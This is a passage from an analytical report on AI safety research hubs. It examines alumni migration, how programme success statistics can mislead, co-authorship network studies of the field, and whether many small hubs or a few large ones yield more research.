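Near the end of the extension, 16 people, most of them at LISA, described their worries about what came next. Between 30 and 50% mentioned visas or location. They saw few opportunities outside the Bay Area and expected trouble getting permission to work there. They also cited the lack of a local research community in places such as India. People like this may stay in London because it is the best hub where they can legally work, even if they would prefer Berkeley.

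ARENA's 2025 participants came to London from Britain, other parts of Europe and the United States, as well as Kenya, Argentina, the Philippines, South Korea and Israel. This is good evidence that a London course can attract people from places with few AI safety jobs. But a survey on the last day can't show whether the participant from Kenya went back to Nairobi, stayed in London or moved to California.

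A few anonymous answers to the 2024 MATS survey describe what people did after leaving. One alumnus returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and tried to turn an idea from MATS into a doctoral project. Another became a member of LISA through MATS and made friends in several research groups there. A third got more people at their university interested in alignment, and their adviser planned to teach a course on AI safety the following semester. A hub might hope for this last result, but it is one person's account, and the survey doesn't name the university.

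Programmes could collect most of the missing data by asking alumni where they lived before the programme and where they live a year after it. GovAI's new database may already contain this information.

### How alumni totals can hide a one-way flow

The next table uses invented numbers. In it, three hubs train 100 people in total, and a year later each of them works on AI safety at one of the three hubs.

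| Trained at | Now at the large hub | Now at the medium hub | Now at the small hub | Total alumni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hub | 36 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Medium hub | 12 | 27 | 1 | 40 |
| Small hub | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| People there now | 56 | 38 | 6 | 100 |

Each hub could truthfully advertise that 100% of its alumni work in AI safety, but that figure doesn't show how many stayed at the hub. The small hub trained 20 people, of whom 15 left, and one person arrived from elsewhere, so it now has six. At the large hub, four people left and 20 arrived.

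Even this table doesn't show where people lived before the programme. If 12 of the 15 who left the small hub had flown in for a fellowship, the hub lost only three local researchers. Most of the Cooperative AI fellows in Cape Town came from other continents, so a fellow who goes back to Brazil, for example, isn't a loss of local talent.

Adding up several programmes' totals can also overstate how many people they have supported, because people can attend more than one. MATS said in August 2026 that it had supported over 630 researchers. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a man who had already completed the LASR and MATS fellowships. If he stays in AI safety, all three programmes can count him as a success, but the field will have gained at most one researcher.

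### Do small hubs lose their best people?

A small hub may train a beginner for months and then lose them to a job in London or Berkeley. This would do particular harm in Cape Town, where the fellowship relied on mentors from abroad. A local researcher with three years' experience could supervise several beginners, so losing one would also reduce the number of people the hub could train. Large hubs also recruit from smaller ones, as Constellation did when it hired the former director of Meridian in Cambridge.

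People in small hubs can argue that those who leave remain useful as mentors and contacts, and sometimes come back. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, took part in MATS, a programme that started in Berkeley, and founded Apollo Research, which he runs. Apollo became an important employer in London and one of LISA's main tenants there. MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He is now a MATS mentor, and in autumn 2025 he gave career advice to ARENA's participants in London.

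Other people have come back in smaller ways:

- Liza Tennant of Google DeepMind took ARENA's previous course and was a guest speaker on the next one. Other alumni with safety jobs advised the new participants individually.
- A research manager at MATS in London used to lead research at Leap Laboratories, a company that grew out of MATS. She also has a lecturing post at the University of Cambridge.
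- GovAI gave permanent jobs to three of its former research scholars.

Some of these people may never have left the London area, so they are better evidence that people stay loyal to a programme than that they return to a city. They also had unusually good reasons to be in London, which has several large AI safety employers. Alumni of a Cape Town hub who wanted to return would find far fewer jobs there.

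Some founders also took experience from one hub and opened another. Most of LISA's founders came from MATS, and Miro Plueckebaum had worked for a London company before he started the Singapore AI Safety Hub. But these people were mostly experienced managers or programme staff, so their careers may not show what a typical fellow will do.

The reply is therefore more convincing for London than for Cape Town or Toronto. People who leave a small hub can still help it by supervising a fellow there by video or recommending its members for jobs. That replaces some of the expertise the hub lost, but it doesn't provide someone to run a reading group or talk to a nervous student in person.

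Keeping every researcher at home isn't obviously better than letting some move. A researcher from Nairobi might get far more done with colleagues in London, and help people in Kenya more by making AI safer everywhere. The hub in the smaller city can still lose from the move, even when the researcher and the field gain.

### Why alumni results don't show what a programme caused

If a programme picks people who are already heading for AI safety, most of its alumni will work in the field even if it teaches them nothing. ARENA openly selects participants partly for how likely they are to pursue safety work. That is sensible for a course that wants its teaching used for safety, but it makes participants' later careers weak evidence of the course's effect.

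An earlier ARENA course shows that counting jobs can overstate a course's effect. At the end of ARENA 5.0, eight participants had confirmed offers of full-time work in technical AI safety, mostly as research scientists or doctoral students. According to ARENA, most of them already had those offers when the course began and had come to prepare for the work. The course can't have led to those offers, though it may well have made the participants better at their jobs.

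MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers, roughly one for every 18 applicants (MATS, 2026). GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and hosted about 80 fellows. People selected from so many applicants would probably have good options even without a stay at a hub.

Ryan Kidd of MATS has argued that the alternatives to the programme are worse than they look. He said that MATS accepted about 15% of applicants at the time, and that many of those it rejected were very capable researchers or engineers who couldn't find anything better. Without such a programme, he thought, junior researchers would apply for a grant, move to a hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. He also said that a capable independent team, rather than MATS, should ideally do the analysis.

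Alumni's own estimates of MATS's effect are encouraging but hard to interpret. In the 2024 survey, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. That figure combines two very different answers, and most of these alumni may have chosen "possibly". Only 24% said MATS had brought a publication forward by a month or more. Grateful alumni may also give the programme too much credit. A few gave it less credit, including one who said the overall experience had been slightly negative and had made them feel out of place in the field.

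In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with useful connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor. The last three could help someone get a job without making them a better researcher. If a MATS alumnus gets a job that an equally good rejected applicant would otherwise have taken, the field is no better off. Kidd would probably reply that organisations were struggling to grow even when they had money. If suitable candidates are that scarce, a programme that helps an employer recognise one does add a researcher to the field.

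Comparing accepted applicants with similar people who were rejected would help to settle this, but none of the alumni results above includes such a comparison. MATS has much of the data needed for one. In its 2026 analysis, application data explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three successive cohorts. Coding test scores predicted admission but not mentors' ratings. Some applicants just below the cut-off are therefore probably as good as some just above it, which makes them a reasonable comparison group.

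MATS put about 63 applicants on the waiting list for summer 2026. In 2028 it could compare how many of them worked in AI safety with the number among the 63 fellows who had only just got in, leaving out anyone who later got a place from the list. If 80% of the fellows and 60% of the waitlisted applicants did, the difference would probably be real. A difference of 80% to 70% could easily be chance, and MATS would need to combine several cohorts to find out.

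However, some of the rejected applicants in the comparison group would probably get into MATS later, since about 26% of those who applied for summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Others would go to LASR Labs or ERA. The comparison would therefore measure the benefit of getting into MATS this year over the next-best option, including reapplying to MATS. It would probably understate how much MATS helps someone with no alternative, but it would give funders a rough estimate of the value of an extra place.

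## How much do researchers at different hubs work together?

Nobody appears to have measured how much researchers at different AI safety hubs work together. Several recent studies have mapped who writes AI safety papers with whom, but they group authors by employer, university or subject, not by hub. These studies still show how closely the wider field is connected, though a large number can easily overstate this.

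### A map of 200 papers

The study closest to this question is *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), by Thieser and colleagues, a group of social science doctoral students. They built co-authorship networks from 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025, chosen by hand to represent what people in the field treat as its canon. They began with landmark papers, then found more by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They checked the collection against four reading lists: LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety, CHAI's recommended materials, the syllabus for Boaz Barak's Harvard course, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. The 200 papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

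They published the results as a draft and asked readers to point out missing or misplaced papers, so the numbers may change.

One of their two networks links every pair of people who wrote a paper together. For a paper with n authors, each link has a weight of 1/√(n − 1). The weight falls as n grows because two people who write a paper with no one else probably know each other better than two people on a team of fifty.

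Thieser and colleagues call this "Newman's weighting", but the physicist they credit used a different formula. Newman, in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, gave each link a weight of 1/(n − 1), on the assumption that an author divides their time equally among their co-authors. The difference grows with the size of the team:

| Authors on the paper | Weight of each link, Thieser and colleagues | Weight of each link, Newman | Total for each author, Thieser and colleagues | Total for each author, Newman |
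|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 3 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 7 | 1 |

Newman's formula adds the same amount to an author's total for each paper, however many people wrote it. The square-root version adds seven times as much for a fifty-author paper as for a two-author paper, so large teams keep more of their influence. The collection averages at least nine authors per paper, and many company papers have far more. It is unclear whether the weights were also used to calculate the centrality scores described below or only to draw the graph.

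The other network links institutions. If a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, the link between the two has a weight of ln(1 + *a* × *b*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The product *a* × *b* is the number of co-author pairs with one person at each institution. Ten authors split evenly make 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs, which gives a weight of ln(26), or about 3.26. If nine of the ten come from one institution, there are 9 × 1 = 9 pairs, which gives ln(10), or about 2.30.

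The logarithm stops papers with many authors from dominating. A hundred authors split evenly make 2,500 pairs, a hundred times as many as ten authors do, but their link has a weight of only about 7.8. The formula also gives more weight to broad collaborations than to those that depend on one person. If a visiting researcher wrote a paper with four people from one organisation at a hub, the link would have a weight of ln(5), or about 1.61, compared with about 1.95 if the five authors were split three and two.

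### What the map shows

Chains of joint papers link more than 95% of the authors into one group, with fewer than 91 outside it. They link 95.6% of the 363 institutions in the same way, leaving out about 16.

Thieser and colleagues used betweenness centrality to find the people who connect others in the network. It counts how many of the shortest chains of co-authors between other people run through a given person. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, but Ana and Chloe have never written together, the shortest chain between Ana and Chloe runs through Ben, which raises his score.

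Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but Thieser and colleagues report that they make up over 60% of authors above the 75th percentile for betweenness and are overrepresented at every threshold. Most had moved between universities and industry in mid-career, rather than publishing as students and then taking their first job. Academics were also overrepresented among authors with high betweenness.

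Taken at face value, these figures conflict. A quarter of 1,815 authors is about 454 people, and 60% of those is about 272, but fewer than 182 authors had several affiliations. If the 60% is right, the group above the threshold has at most about 300 people, or a sixth of the authors.

The likely reason is that most authors score zero. Someone with only one paper in the collection can't be a go-between, because all their co-authors are already directly linked to one another through that paper. If more than three-quarters of authors score zero, the 75th percentile is also zero, and "above the 75th percentile" means everyone with a score above zero.

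This also weakens the finding. An author usually needs at least two papers in the collection to list different affiliations, and needs at least two to score above zero. People with several affiliations would therefore be overrepresented among the go-betweens even if changing jobs did nothing to connect the field. A fairer test would compare them with people who wrote as many papers at a single institution.

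These career moves are not necessarily moves between hubs. Someone who leaves the University of California, Berkeley, for Anthropic moves from academia to industry but may stay in the San Francisco Bay Area.

For institutions, Thieser and colleagues used a different score, eigenvector centrality, which is high when an institution's partners are well connected. Elite universities scored highest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers but ranked much lower, because their researchers write mostly with one another.

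The last measure, assortativity, compares the share of collaborative links that join institutions of the same type with the share expected by chance. The formula is (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share). A score of 1 means that institutions work only with their own type, and 0 means that type makes no difference. Thieser and colleagues found a score of 0.087, apparently for sectors such as universities, companies and nonprofits. If 40% of links would fall within a sector by chance, that score means that about 45% do.

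They conclude that AI safety is more a "trading zone" than a unified field, with institutions from different sectors exchanging knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy but staying independent. The low assortativity score fits this, although they also describe dense clusters of institutions of the same type, which one would expect to raise it. The score measures only how sectors mix, so it would be the same even if every joint paper came from people in one city.

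### Why a connected field may still have little exchange

Other sciences come close to the 95% figure. Newman studied papers from 1995 to 1999 in seven collections covering physics, biomedicine and computer science. The largest connected group contained 57% of the authors in the computer science collection, 71% in theoretical high-energy physics, and 85 to 93% in the other five. He thought gaps in the data might explain the two low figures. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (2011) says that in most fields, nearly all authors who collaborate belong to one connected group from very early on.

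The way Thieser and colleagues collected papers would also have raised the figure. They found some by searching for prominent researchers, and a paper found through an author already in the collection is connected to it by definition. Large teams also raise it, since a nine-author paper needs to share only one author with another paper to connect everybody on both.

The percentage of researchers who are connected doesn't show how much hubs work together. Suppose two hubs have 50 researchers each, and the researchers at each hub are all connected, directly or indirectly, by papers written only with colleagues there. If one researcher then spends a summer at the other hub and writes a single paper with someone there, all 100 people are in one group, and the study would report that 100% of researchers are connected. It would report the same figure if 50 people made the trip.

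Newman found something similar in physics. On average, 64% of the shortest chains of co-authors leading to a physicist passed through one of that person's collaborators, and another 17% passed through a second. A fellow in Cape Town who writes one paper with a mentor at MIT would be only a few steps from most of the field, but nearly all of those connections would go through the mentor.

Newman was more positive about large connected groups. He thought they showed that most scientists could be reached through colleagues who knew each other personally, and that new results could spread in a few steps. His view is reasonable for teams of two or three, but he made an exception for physics papers with hundreds of authors, many of whom have never met. The same exception probably applies to some AI company papers.

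### Objections to the 200 papers

Readers of the draft mostly objected to the choice of papers. The most serious objection about hubs came from Ryan Kidd of MATS, who thought 200 papers was a small number, since MATS alone had contributed to about 185. He asked whether the collection included work from programmes such as LASR Labs, ERA, PIBBSS and Pivotal, and estimated that adding everything these organisations list on their websites would bring the total to 400 or 500.

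Papers from LASR Labs, Pivotal and MATS are the most likely to have been written at a hub. LASR Labs and Pivotal work from LISA in London, and MATS fellows work in Berkeley and London. Leaving these papers out of an analysis could make the field look more dependent on universities and companies than it is.

Kidd also suspected that fellowships had made universities look more central than they were. A fellowship draws its mentors from universities and companies, and a fellow who is also a doctoral student may list only the university as an affiliation. A paper written at LISA in London during a fellowship could then appear in the data as a collaboration between two universities outside London. Thieser's team accepted that this could be happening. They planned to check how common it was and to show how many people with several affiliations were mentors or fellows.

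Another commenter suggested comparing the map with one based on a much larger, less selective collection of papers. The team agreed and hoped to do so eventually, but worried that choosing papers by keyword would distort the results in a field with so many kinds of participants.

Another commenter pointed out that the reading lists reflect what some people consider important, and proposed studying citations instead. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers, has about 5,000 citations. Thieser answered that every hand-picked sample is "opinionated", which was why the team wanted readers' help. She found citations harder to interpret, because a researcher can cite a paper to attack it, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. Writing a paper together is a much clearer sign of collaboration, but counting joint papers would miss any ideas that spread from Berkeley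 to Singapore only through reading and citation.

Thieser said the team wanted a comparison and had considered also mapping research on AI capabilities, another area of computer science, or a different technology with strong ties to industry. Such a comparison would provide some of the missing baseline if the team collected both sets of papers in the same way.

### Safety papers at three conferences

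A much larger count from 2026 avoids hand-picking by covering all 55,794 papers accepted at the main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026. It excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model classified 2,328 of the papers (4.2%) as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The number rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, or 8.3% of the papers counted that year.

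The compilers also searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They could retrieve the full text of about 2,300 papers, and about 600 of these had a confirmed connection to at least one organisation, programme or funder on the list.

The compilers also estimated which organisation had led each of those papers. MATS came first with 48, followed by Mila, the Montreal research institute, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. A fellowship could count as the leader even if the authors mentioned it only in the acknowledgements, so this method credits fellowships with some of the papers that Kidd feared a list of affiliations would assign to universities. Mila's figure is probably too high, because the compilers were more generous to nonprofit institutes than to companies.

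The order changes if a paper counts for every company with an author on it, with Google DeepMind at 107 papers, OpenAI at 74 and Anthropic at 51. DeepMind led only about two-fifths of the conference papers its staff helped to write, so it doesn't seem especially inward-looking. The 200-paper study may give a different impression because it includes famous papers that companies wrote alone and didn't necessarily send to a conference. A company can work closely with outsiders on its ordinary research and still keep its best-known projects in-house.

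Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers, compared with ten for the next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. A shared funder is weak evidence of collaboration, since two research groups with the same funder may never have been in contact.

Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available text, only 150 (about 16%) had a known link to an organisation or funder on the list, compared with five of nine papers in 2019. The organisations published far more than before, but most of the growth came from people outside them.

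The 16% is a lower bound. The compilers think they missed about a tenth of affiliations, and a university researcher who spent three months at a hub without mentioning it would count as an outsider. The definition of safety also includes a lot of work that hubs don't specialise in. About a quarter of the safety papers were on adversarial robustness or red-teaming, which test how models respond to deliberate attacks, and many researchers study those subjects for ordinary security reasons.

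The conference papers also leave out much of the hubs' work. Only nine of the 2,328 papers were about AI control, a major interest of Redwood Research in Berkeley, and 26 were about policy and governance. Researchers often publish such work as reports, preprints, workshop papers or blog posts. MATS led 48 of the conference papers, while Kidd put its total contributions at about 185. The two counts use different rules, but the gap suggests that most of its papers either appeared elsewhere or were led by another organisation.

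### The divide between safety and ethics

A third network study examines whether people who work on AI safety collaborate with people who work on AI ethics, meaning present harms such as bias and unfair treatment. It doesn't sort authors by place either, but it does compare its results with what would be expected by chance. The divide between safety and ethics also resembles the one between the African Hub in Cape Town and LISA.

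In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that didn't belong. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Just under 10% were mixed.

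The network of people covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, each labelled by field according to what they had written. Of the links between them, 83.1% joined people from the same field. The figure was 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for links involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure can be higher than both because a link between the fields lowers each field's figure but counts only once in the total.

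These percentages are consistent with each other if about 47% of the links are within safety, 36% within ethics and 17% between the two. Those shares total 100%, which leaves no links for mixed authors, who made up 51% of the 4,564. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have left mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each one to the nearer side. If they left them out, the 83.1% figure excludes the people most likely to connect the fields.

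With this mix of links, about 51% of them would fall within a field by chance, so the divide has an assortativity of about 0.66, far above the 0.087 that Thieser and colleagues found for institutions. Some of the difference comes from the method, because two people who write a safety paper together each get a safety paper on their record, which pushes both towards the same label. Coauthorship has no such effect on the university and company labels.

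Roytburg and Miller also asked how much the two fields depend on a few well-connected people. To find out what chance would produce, they kept the network as it was, handed out the safety and ethics labels at random, and repeated the measurements:

| Measure | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
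| Shortest chains between the fields that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Pairs of one safety and one ethics author within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The 58.0% is only 5.1 percentage points above the 52.9% beside it. A few prolific people connect almost any two halves of this network, so most of the concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. This is also true of the 88.1%, which the abstract mistakenly attributes to 5% of papers rather than 5% of authors. The last row is better evidence of a divide, because a safety researcher is about a fifth less likely than chance would predict to be within five steps of an ethics researcher.

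Roytburg and Miller also describe the connections between the fields as extremely fragile, because removing the 100 best-connected authors reduces the share passing through the top 1% to zero. But the share also falls to zero with random labels. The top 1% of 4,564 people is only about 46, so removing 100 presumably removes all of them.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* studied the same divide using the text of papers instead of their author lists. The language model GPT-6 Luna graded how far each paper discussed the other field's concerns and combined them with its own. Of the papers with available text, 95.4% were classed as "disengagement", and only 59 made a serious attempt to bring the fields together. A paper got the lowest grade just for never mentioning the other field, which doesn't necessarily reflect a refusal to engage. Someone who studies the internal workings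 of a small neural network may have had no reason to discuss biased hiring software.

That paper also has a limitation that applies to hubs. Its data could show which problems the two fields share, but not whether the communities can work together. It leaves that question to sociologists and anthropologists, who would have to observe the communities.

### Why hubs are missing from the data

Authors seldom list their hub as an affiliation, so a database built from affiliations links their papers to their employers or universities instead, even when a paper began with a conversation at Constellation.

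The next table uses invented cases to show how this can mislead in both directions.

| What happens | What the author list shows | Is it exchange between hubs? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of two LISA tenants write a paper together | Two institutions working together | No |
| A FAR.AI researcher based at Trajectory Labs in Toronto writes with a colleague at FAR Labs in Berkeley | One institution working alone | Yes |
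| A doctoral student from a city with no hub visits Constellation and writes with someone from Redwood Research | A university working with a nonprofit | No, though the visit may have been just as useful |
| A mentor based at a Berkeley hub supervises a fellow in Cape Town by video, and both sign the paper | The mentor's employer working with the fellow's university | Yes, but nobody travelled |
| A researcher visiting from Singapore gets an idea from someone at LISA and writes the paper alone | One author | Yes |

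Knowing each author's city would help with only some of these cases. Two people in London may both work at LISA, or they may work at opposite ends of the city. A paper with MATS in its acknowledgements could come from Berkeley or London. Publication also takes months, so an author may have moved and listed a new employer by the time a paper appears.

Other kinds of map also don't show who works together. *A genealogy of AI safety* connects 129 organisations, funders and other participants through 323 events such as foundings, grants and publications, and finds that Anthropic is the best connected. It can show that a hub opened or received money, but not whom its members worked with afterwards.

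Acknowledgements are a more promising source. In the conference count, they showed fellowships that affiliations alone would not have, and the same search could include Constellation, FAR Labs, LISA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. It would miss authors who don't thank their hub, and it would probably pick up fellowships more often than offices, because people may be more likely to thank a programme that paid them a stipend than an office that gave them a desk.

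Dated lists of members and visitors would be better still. Someone could match them to published papers, label each author by their hub at the time, and calculate assortativity for hubs as Thieser and colleagues did for institutions. Suppose three hubs account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the people in a set of joint papers. If place made no difference, 46% of the links between co-authors would be within a single hub (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). If the real figure were 80%, the assortativity score would be (0.80 − 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.46), or about 0.63, which would show that researchers work mostly with people at their own hub. If it were 50%, the score would be only about 0.07.

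Even that wouldn't show that visits caused the joint papers, because researchers often visit people they already work with. Dates would help tell new collaborations from old ones. A visit is a plausible cause if two researchers at different hubs first published together within a year or two after one visited the other's hub, especially if similar pairs who never visited each other rarely started publishing together.

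The hubs probably already have most of the data needed to measure how much their researchers work together. LISA and Constellation must know who has had a desk and when, and the researchers' papers are public. Some members might not want their names in a dataset, but a researcher could work with the lists privately and publish only the totals.

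## Would more hubs help, or fewer and larger ones?

The choice between more hubs and larger ones mostly arises when somebody has money or an experienced organiser to spare. Either could go to a city without a hub, or to Berkeley or London, where researchers already have plenty of colleagues. Nobody appears to have compared the two options directly, so the arguments rely on experience at existing hubs and on studies of other sciences.

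### The case for more hubs

Many AI safety jobs require people to live near an existing hub, or strongly favour those who do. This suits a recent graduate much better than a security engineer in Seattle with a mortgage and two children at school. If Seattle had a hub, she could go to talks after work, get to know people who hire, and eventually work from Seattle for an organisation elsewhere. Someone could also start an organisation there and hire locally, creating AI safety jobs where there were none.

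In *Start an AIS safety field-building organization*, an adviser to local groups especially hopes that experienced professionals will found city and national organisations, because such founders attract other experienced professionals.

Visa rules keep some people out of some hubs. In the comments on *AI Safety Hub Serbia Soft Launch*, a reader asked why the organisers hadn't chosen Budapest, Prague or Lisbon, which are also cheap and in European time zones. The reply was that many people with weaker passports can't get into any of those cities, whereas Serbia admits Westerners and citizens of many countries further east without a visa. For a researcher who can't enter Britain or the United States, an office in Belgrade may be the only hub they can get to.

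Supporters also hope that separate communities will make different mistakes. If most researchers share an office, a funder and a circle of friends, they may all overlook the same problem. People in another city might notice it, if they think independently.

### The case for concentration

A large hub can offer things that a small one couldn't provide even with more money. Constellation gives founders of new organisations desks among its researchers, a staff member who knows their plans, introductions to funders, and contact with a few other founding teams. At a large hub, a researcher with a half-formed idea can find someone at lunch who knows the subject well enough to criticise it, while in an office of 15 people nobody else may work on that subject.

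The number of possible pairs of collaborators grows much faster than the number of people in a hub. Fifteen people can form 105 pairs, and 200 can form 19,900. Most of those pairs would have nothing to work on together, but a researcher with an unusual specialty is far more likely to find a partner among 199 colleagues than among 14.

People who can start and run organisations are scarce too. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* describes founders, managers, operations staff and training organisers as one of the field's largest shortages. Someone able to open a hub in Denver could instead manage a research team or run a fellowship. A new hub also has to attract members before it has a community to offer them, so its founder may spend months with a half-empty office.

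A new hub can even do harm if it persuades people to stay when they would learn more elsewhere. For example, a promising graduate in Toronto might settle for a pleasant office at home instead of moving to Berkeley to learn from the best researchers in her specialty, and the local hub would still count her as a success.

Cost is a less convincing argument for concentration. A new office has fixed costs, but salaries are higher in the Bay Area. Kairos, a nonprofit that runs training programmes and supports university groups, advertises senior jobs with a base salary of up to $195,000, or up to $270,000 in the Bay Area, 38% more. It also pays extra in London, Washington, Boston and New York, so the savings would come mainly from hiring in cities without a large hub.

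### Laboratories in Paris and inventors in America

It is hard to tell whether sharing a building leads people to collaborate, because people who want to collaborate often choose to be near each other. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) gets around this problem by using the Jussieu campus in Paris, where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move. The laboratories had little say and went wherever there was space, so some got new neighbours more or less by accident (Clancy, *What's New Under the Sun*).

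Catalini found that laboratories that became neighbours were 3.5 times as likely to do research together. Most of the effect came from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. While laboratories were neighbours, their topics and the papers they cited became more alike. After they separated, their research diverged, but they didn't collaborate less.

The first result should apply fairly well to hubs, which bring together people from different organisations who might never have met. But the Paris laboratories had salaries, equipment and staff, so they could act on a good idea. An independent researcher whose grant ends in two months may find an ideal collaborator and still have to leave. The result on topics supports both sides of the argument. Researchers who work near each other learn from each other, but the field may lose some of its variety if they all work in the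 same place.

Studies of whole cities support concentration. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti compared American inventors' output with the number of other inventors in their field and city. A 10% larger cluster led to 0.66% more patents a year from a top inventor, according to Route Fifty (2019). A computer scientist who moved from a median-sized cluster to one at the 75th percentile would become 12% more productive.

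Productive inventors might prefer big cities, so Moretti also made estimates based on firms with laboratories in several cities, and got similar results. He calculated that spreading each field's inventors evenly across cities would cut the number of American patents by 11.07%. Inventors in small clusters would produce more, but this gain would be smaller than the drop in output from those in large clusters.

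Nobody proposes spreading AI safety researchers evenly, and many people at a new hub wouldn't have come from an old one. A made-up example shows how much it matters where they come from. Suppose a large hub has 300 researchers and a new one opens elsewhere with 30. If hub size affects researchers' output as cluster size affects the output of the inventors Moretti studied, each person at the small hub produces about 15% less than they would at the large one. In the table, one unit is what a researcher at the large hub produced before the new hub opened.

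| What the 30 would otherwise have done | Output of large hub | Output of new hub | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 would have done no AI safety work | 300.0 | 25.6 | 325.6 |
| 15 would have done none, 15 would have been at the large hub | 284.0 | 25.6 | 309.6 |
| 6 would have done none, 24 would have been at the large hub | 274.4 | 25.6 | 300.0 |
| All 30 would have been at the large hub | 268.0 | 25.6 | 293.6 |

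On these assumptions, the new hub increases total output as long as more than a fifth of its members would otherwise have stayed out of the field. Working in a small hub reduces a researcher's output, but by much less than never entering the field would.

The example probably overstates the case for small hubs, though. It assumes newcomers are as capable as the people at the large hub, and ignores what the founders and the money could have achieved elsewhere. Moretti's figures are for top inventors, and a beginner with nobody nearby to learn from could lose far more than 15%. He also measured patents rather than safety papers, and his clusters include everyone in a field across a whole city, not just the people in one office.

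A hub's large employers matter as well as its size. According to Route Fifty, Moretti estimated that Microsoft's presence makes computer science inventors in Seattle more than 8% more productive. London and the Bay Area may get a similar benefit from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But Moretti also found that after Kodak's collapse roughly halved the high-tech cluster in Rochester, New York, inventors at other firms there became about a fifth less productive relative to inventors elsewhere. That is several times the loss that cluster size alone would predict. A small hub that depends on one organization runs the same kind of risk.

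### Meeting without moving

If researchers mainly need to be close to start working together, they may not need to live in the same city for long. Clancy's conclusion from the Paris study and other research is roughly that nearness matters a lot for forming and strengthening relationships, but much less for keeping them going. A three-month visit to Berkeley could then be worth more than three months of work, because the visitor could keep collaborating with people there from home.

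People who move away may also help the colleagues they leave behind. Sharoni (2023) studied inventors whose collaborators had relocated, and argued that the move could help or hurt those who stayed. They lose a productive partner, but the partner may send back new techniques and ideas, even if the two never patent anything together again. In a small hub, the outcome probably depends on whether the people who remain have anyone else to work with.

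Short events are cheaper than either a hub or a long visit. Catalini mentions joint meetings and conferences as ways to recreate some of the benefits of sharing a building. FAR.AI holds its Alignment Workshop in different cities for this purpose. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a one-day meeting in July 2026, with a programme committee from KAIST in South Korea and Fudan University in Shanghai. Earlier workshops took place in cities including Vienna and New Orleans, neither of which has a well-known AI safety office.

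Kairos, a training organisation, now considers short residential workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard of AI safety to work on it full-time. It expected to run six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. Its own staff mostly work remotely and gather three times a year. Kairos is judging its own programmes, but its view suggests that a city without a hub might get some of the benefits of one by paying for people to travel to workshops.

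Another option is to connect small groups so that no group has to do everything itself. *Scaling AI Safety in Europe* recommends starting locally, then building national networks and finally an international one. Connected groups could share courses and speakers, but their members would still need somewhere to work.

### Do new hubs find mentors or use them up?

The shortage of senior supervisors that MATS found in its 23 interviews of late 2025 is the best recent evidence for concentration. Because each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality falls, technical organisations hired people who needed little supervision, even when they had money to train others. (Some larger ones had the opposite problem, with enough capacity but not enough approved posts.)

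A hub that mainly recruits beginners could make the shortage of mentors worse. Unless a new hub brings in new mentors, it mostly changes who gets the existing ones. The Cape Town fellowship, for example, relied on mentors at institutions abroad, and a mentor who spends an hour on a video call with Cape Town has an hour less for somebody in London.

New hubs could find mentors whom the large ones miss, such as professors who won't leave their universities or senior engineers with families. Remote employees of safety organisations could also supervise people in person there. But a professor who is new to AI safety needs time to learn the field, and her recommendation may not count for much at first. The managers MATS interviewed trusted references from people they knew, and found ordinary academic ones nearly useless because every professor praises their students.

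Some of this can be fixed without anyone moving. Interviewees suggested a standard form for mentors to rate qualities such as independence and judgement about what to research. Kairos plans to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors at SPAR, its research programme. It expected well over 500 participants in SPAR's latest round. One resident in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* was testing a course for new managers, because people in the field usually become managers without training.

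The interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, and to make judgement and the ability to direct AI systems more valuable. If they are right, a hub that attracts five experienced people could help more than one that trains 30 beginners. MATS chose the organisations, treated the results as impressions rather than statistics, and held fewer interviews about governance. The shortage of mentors may well be less severe in governance.

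### An organiser who leaves after six months

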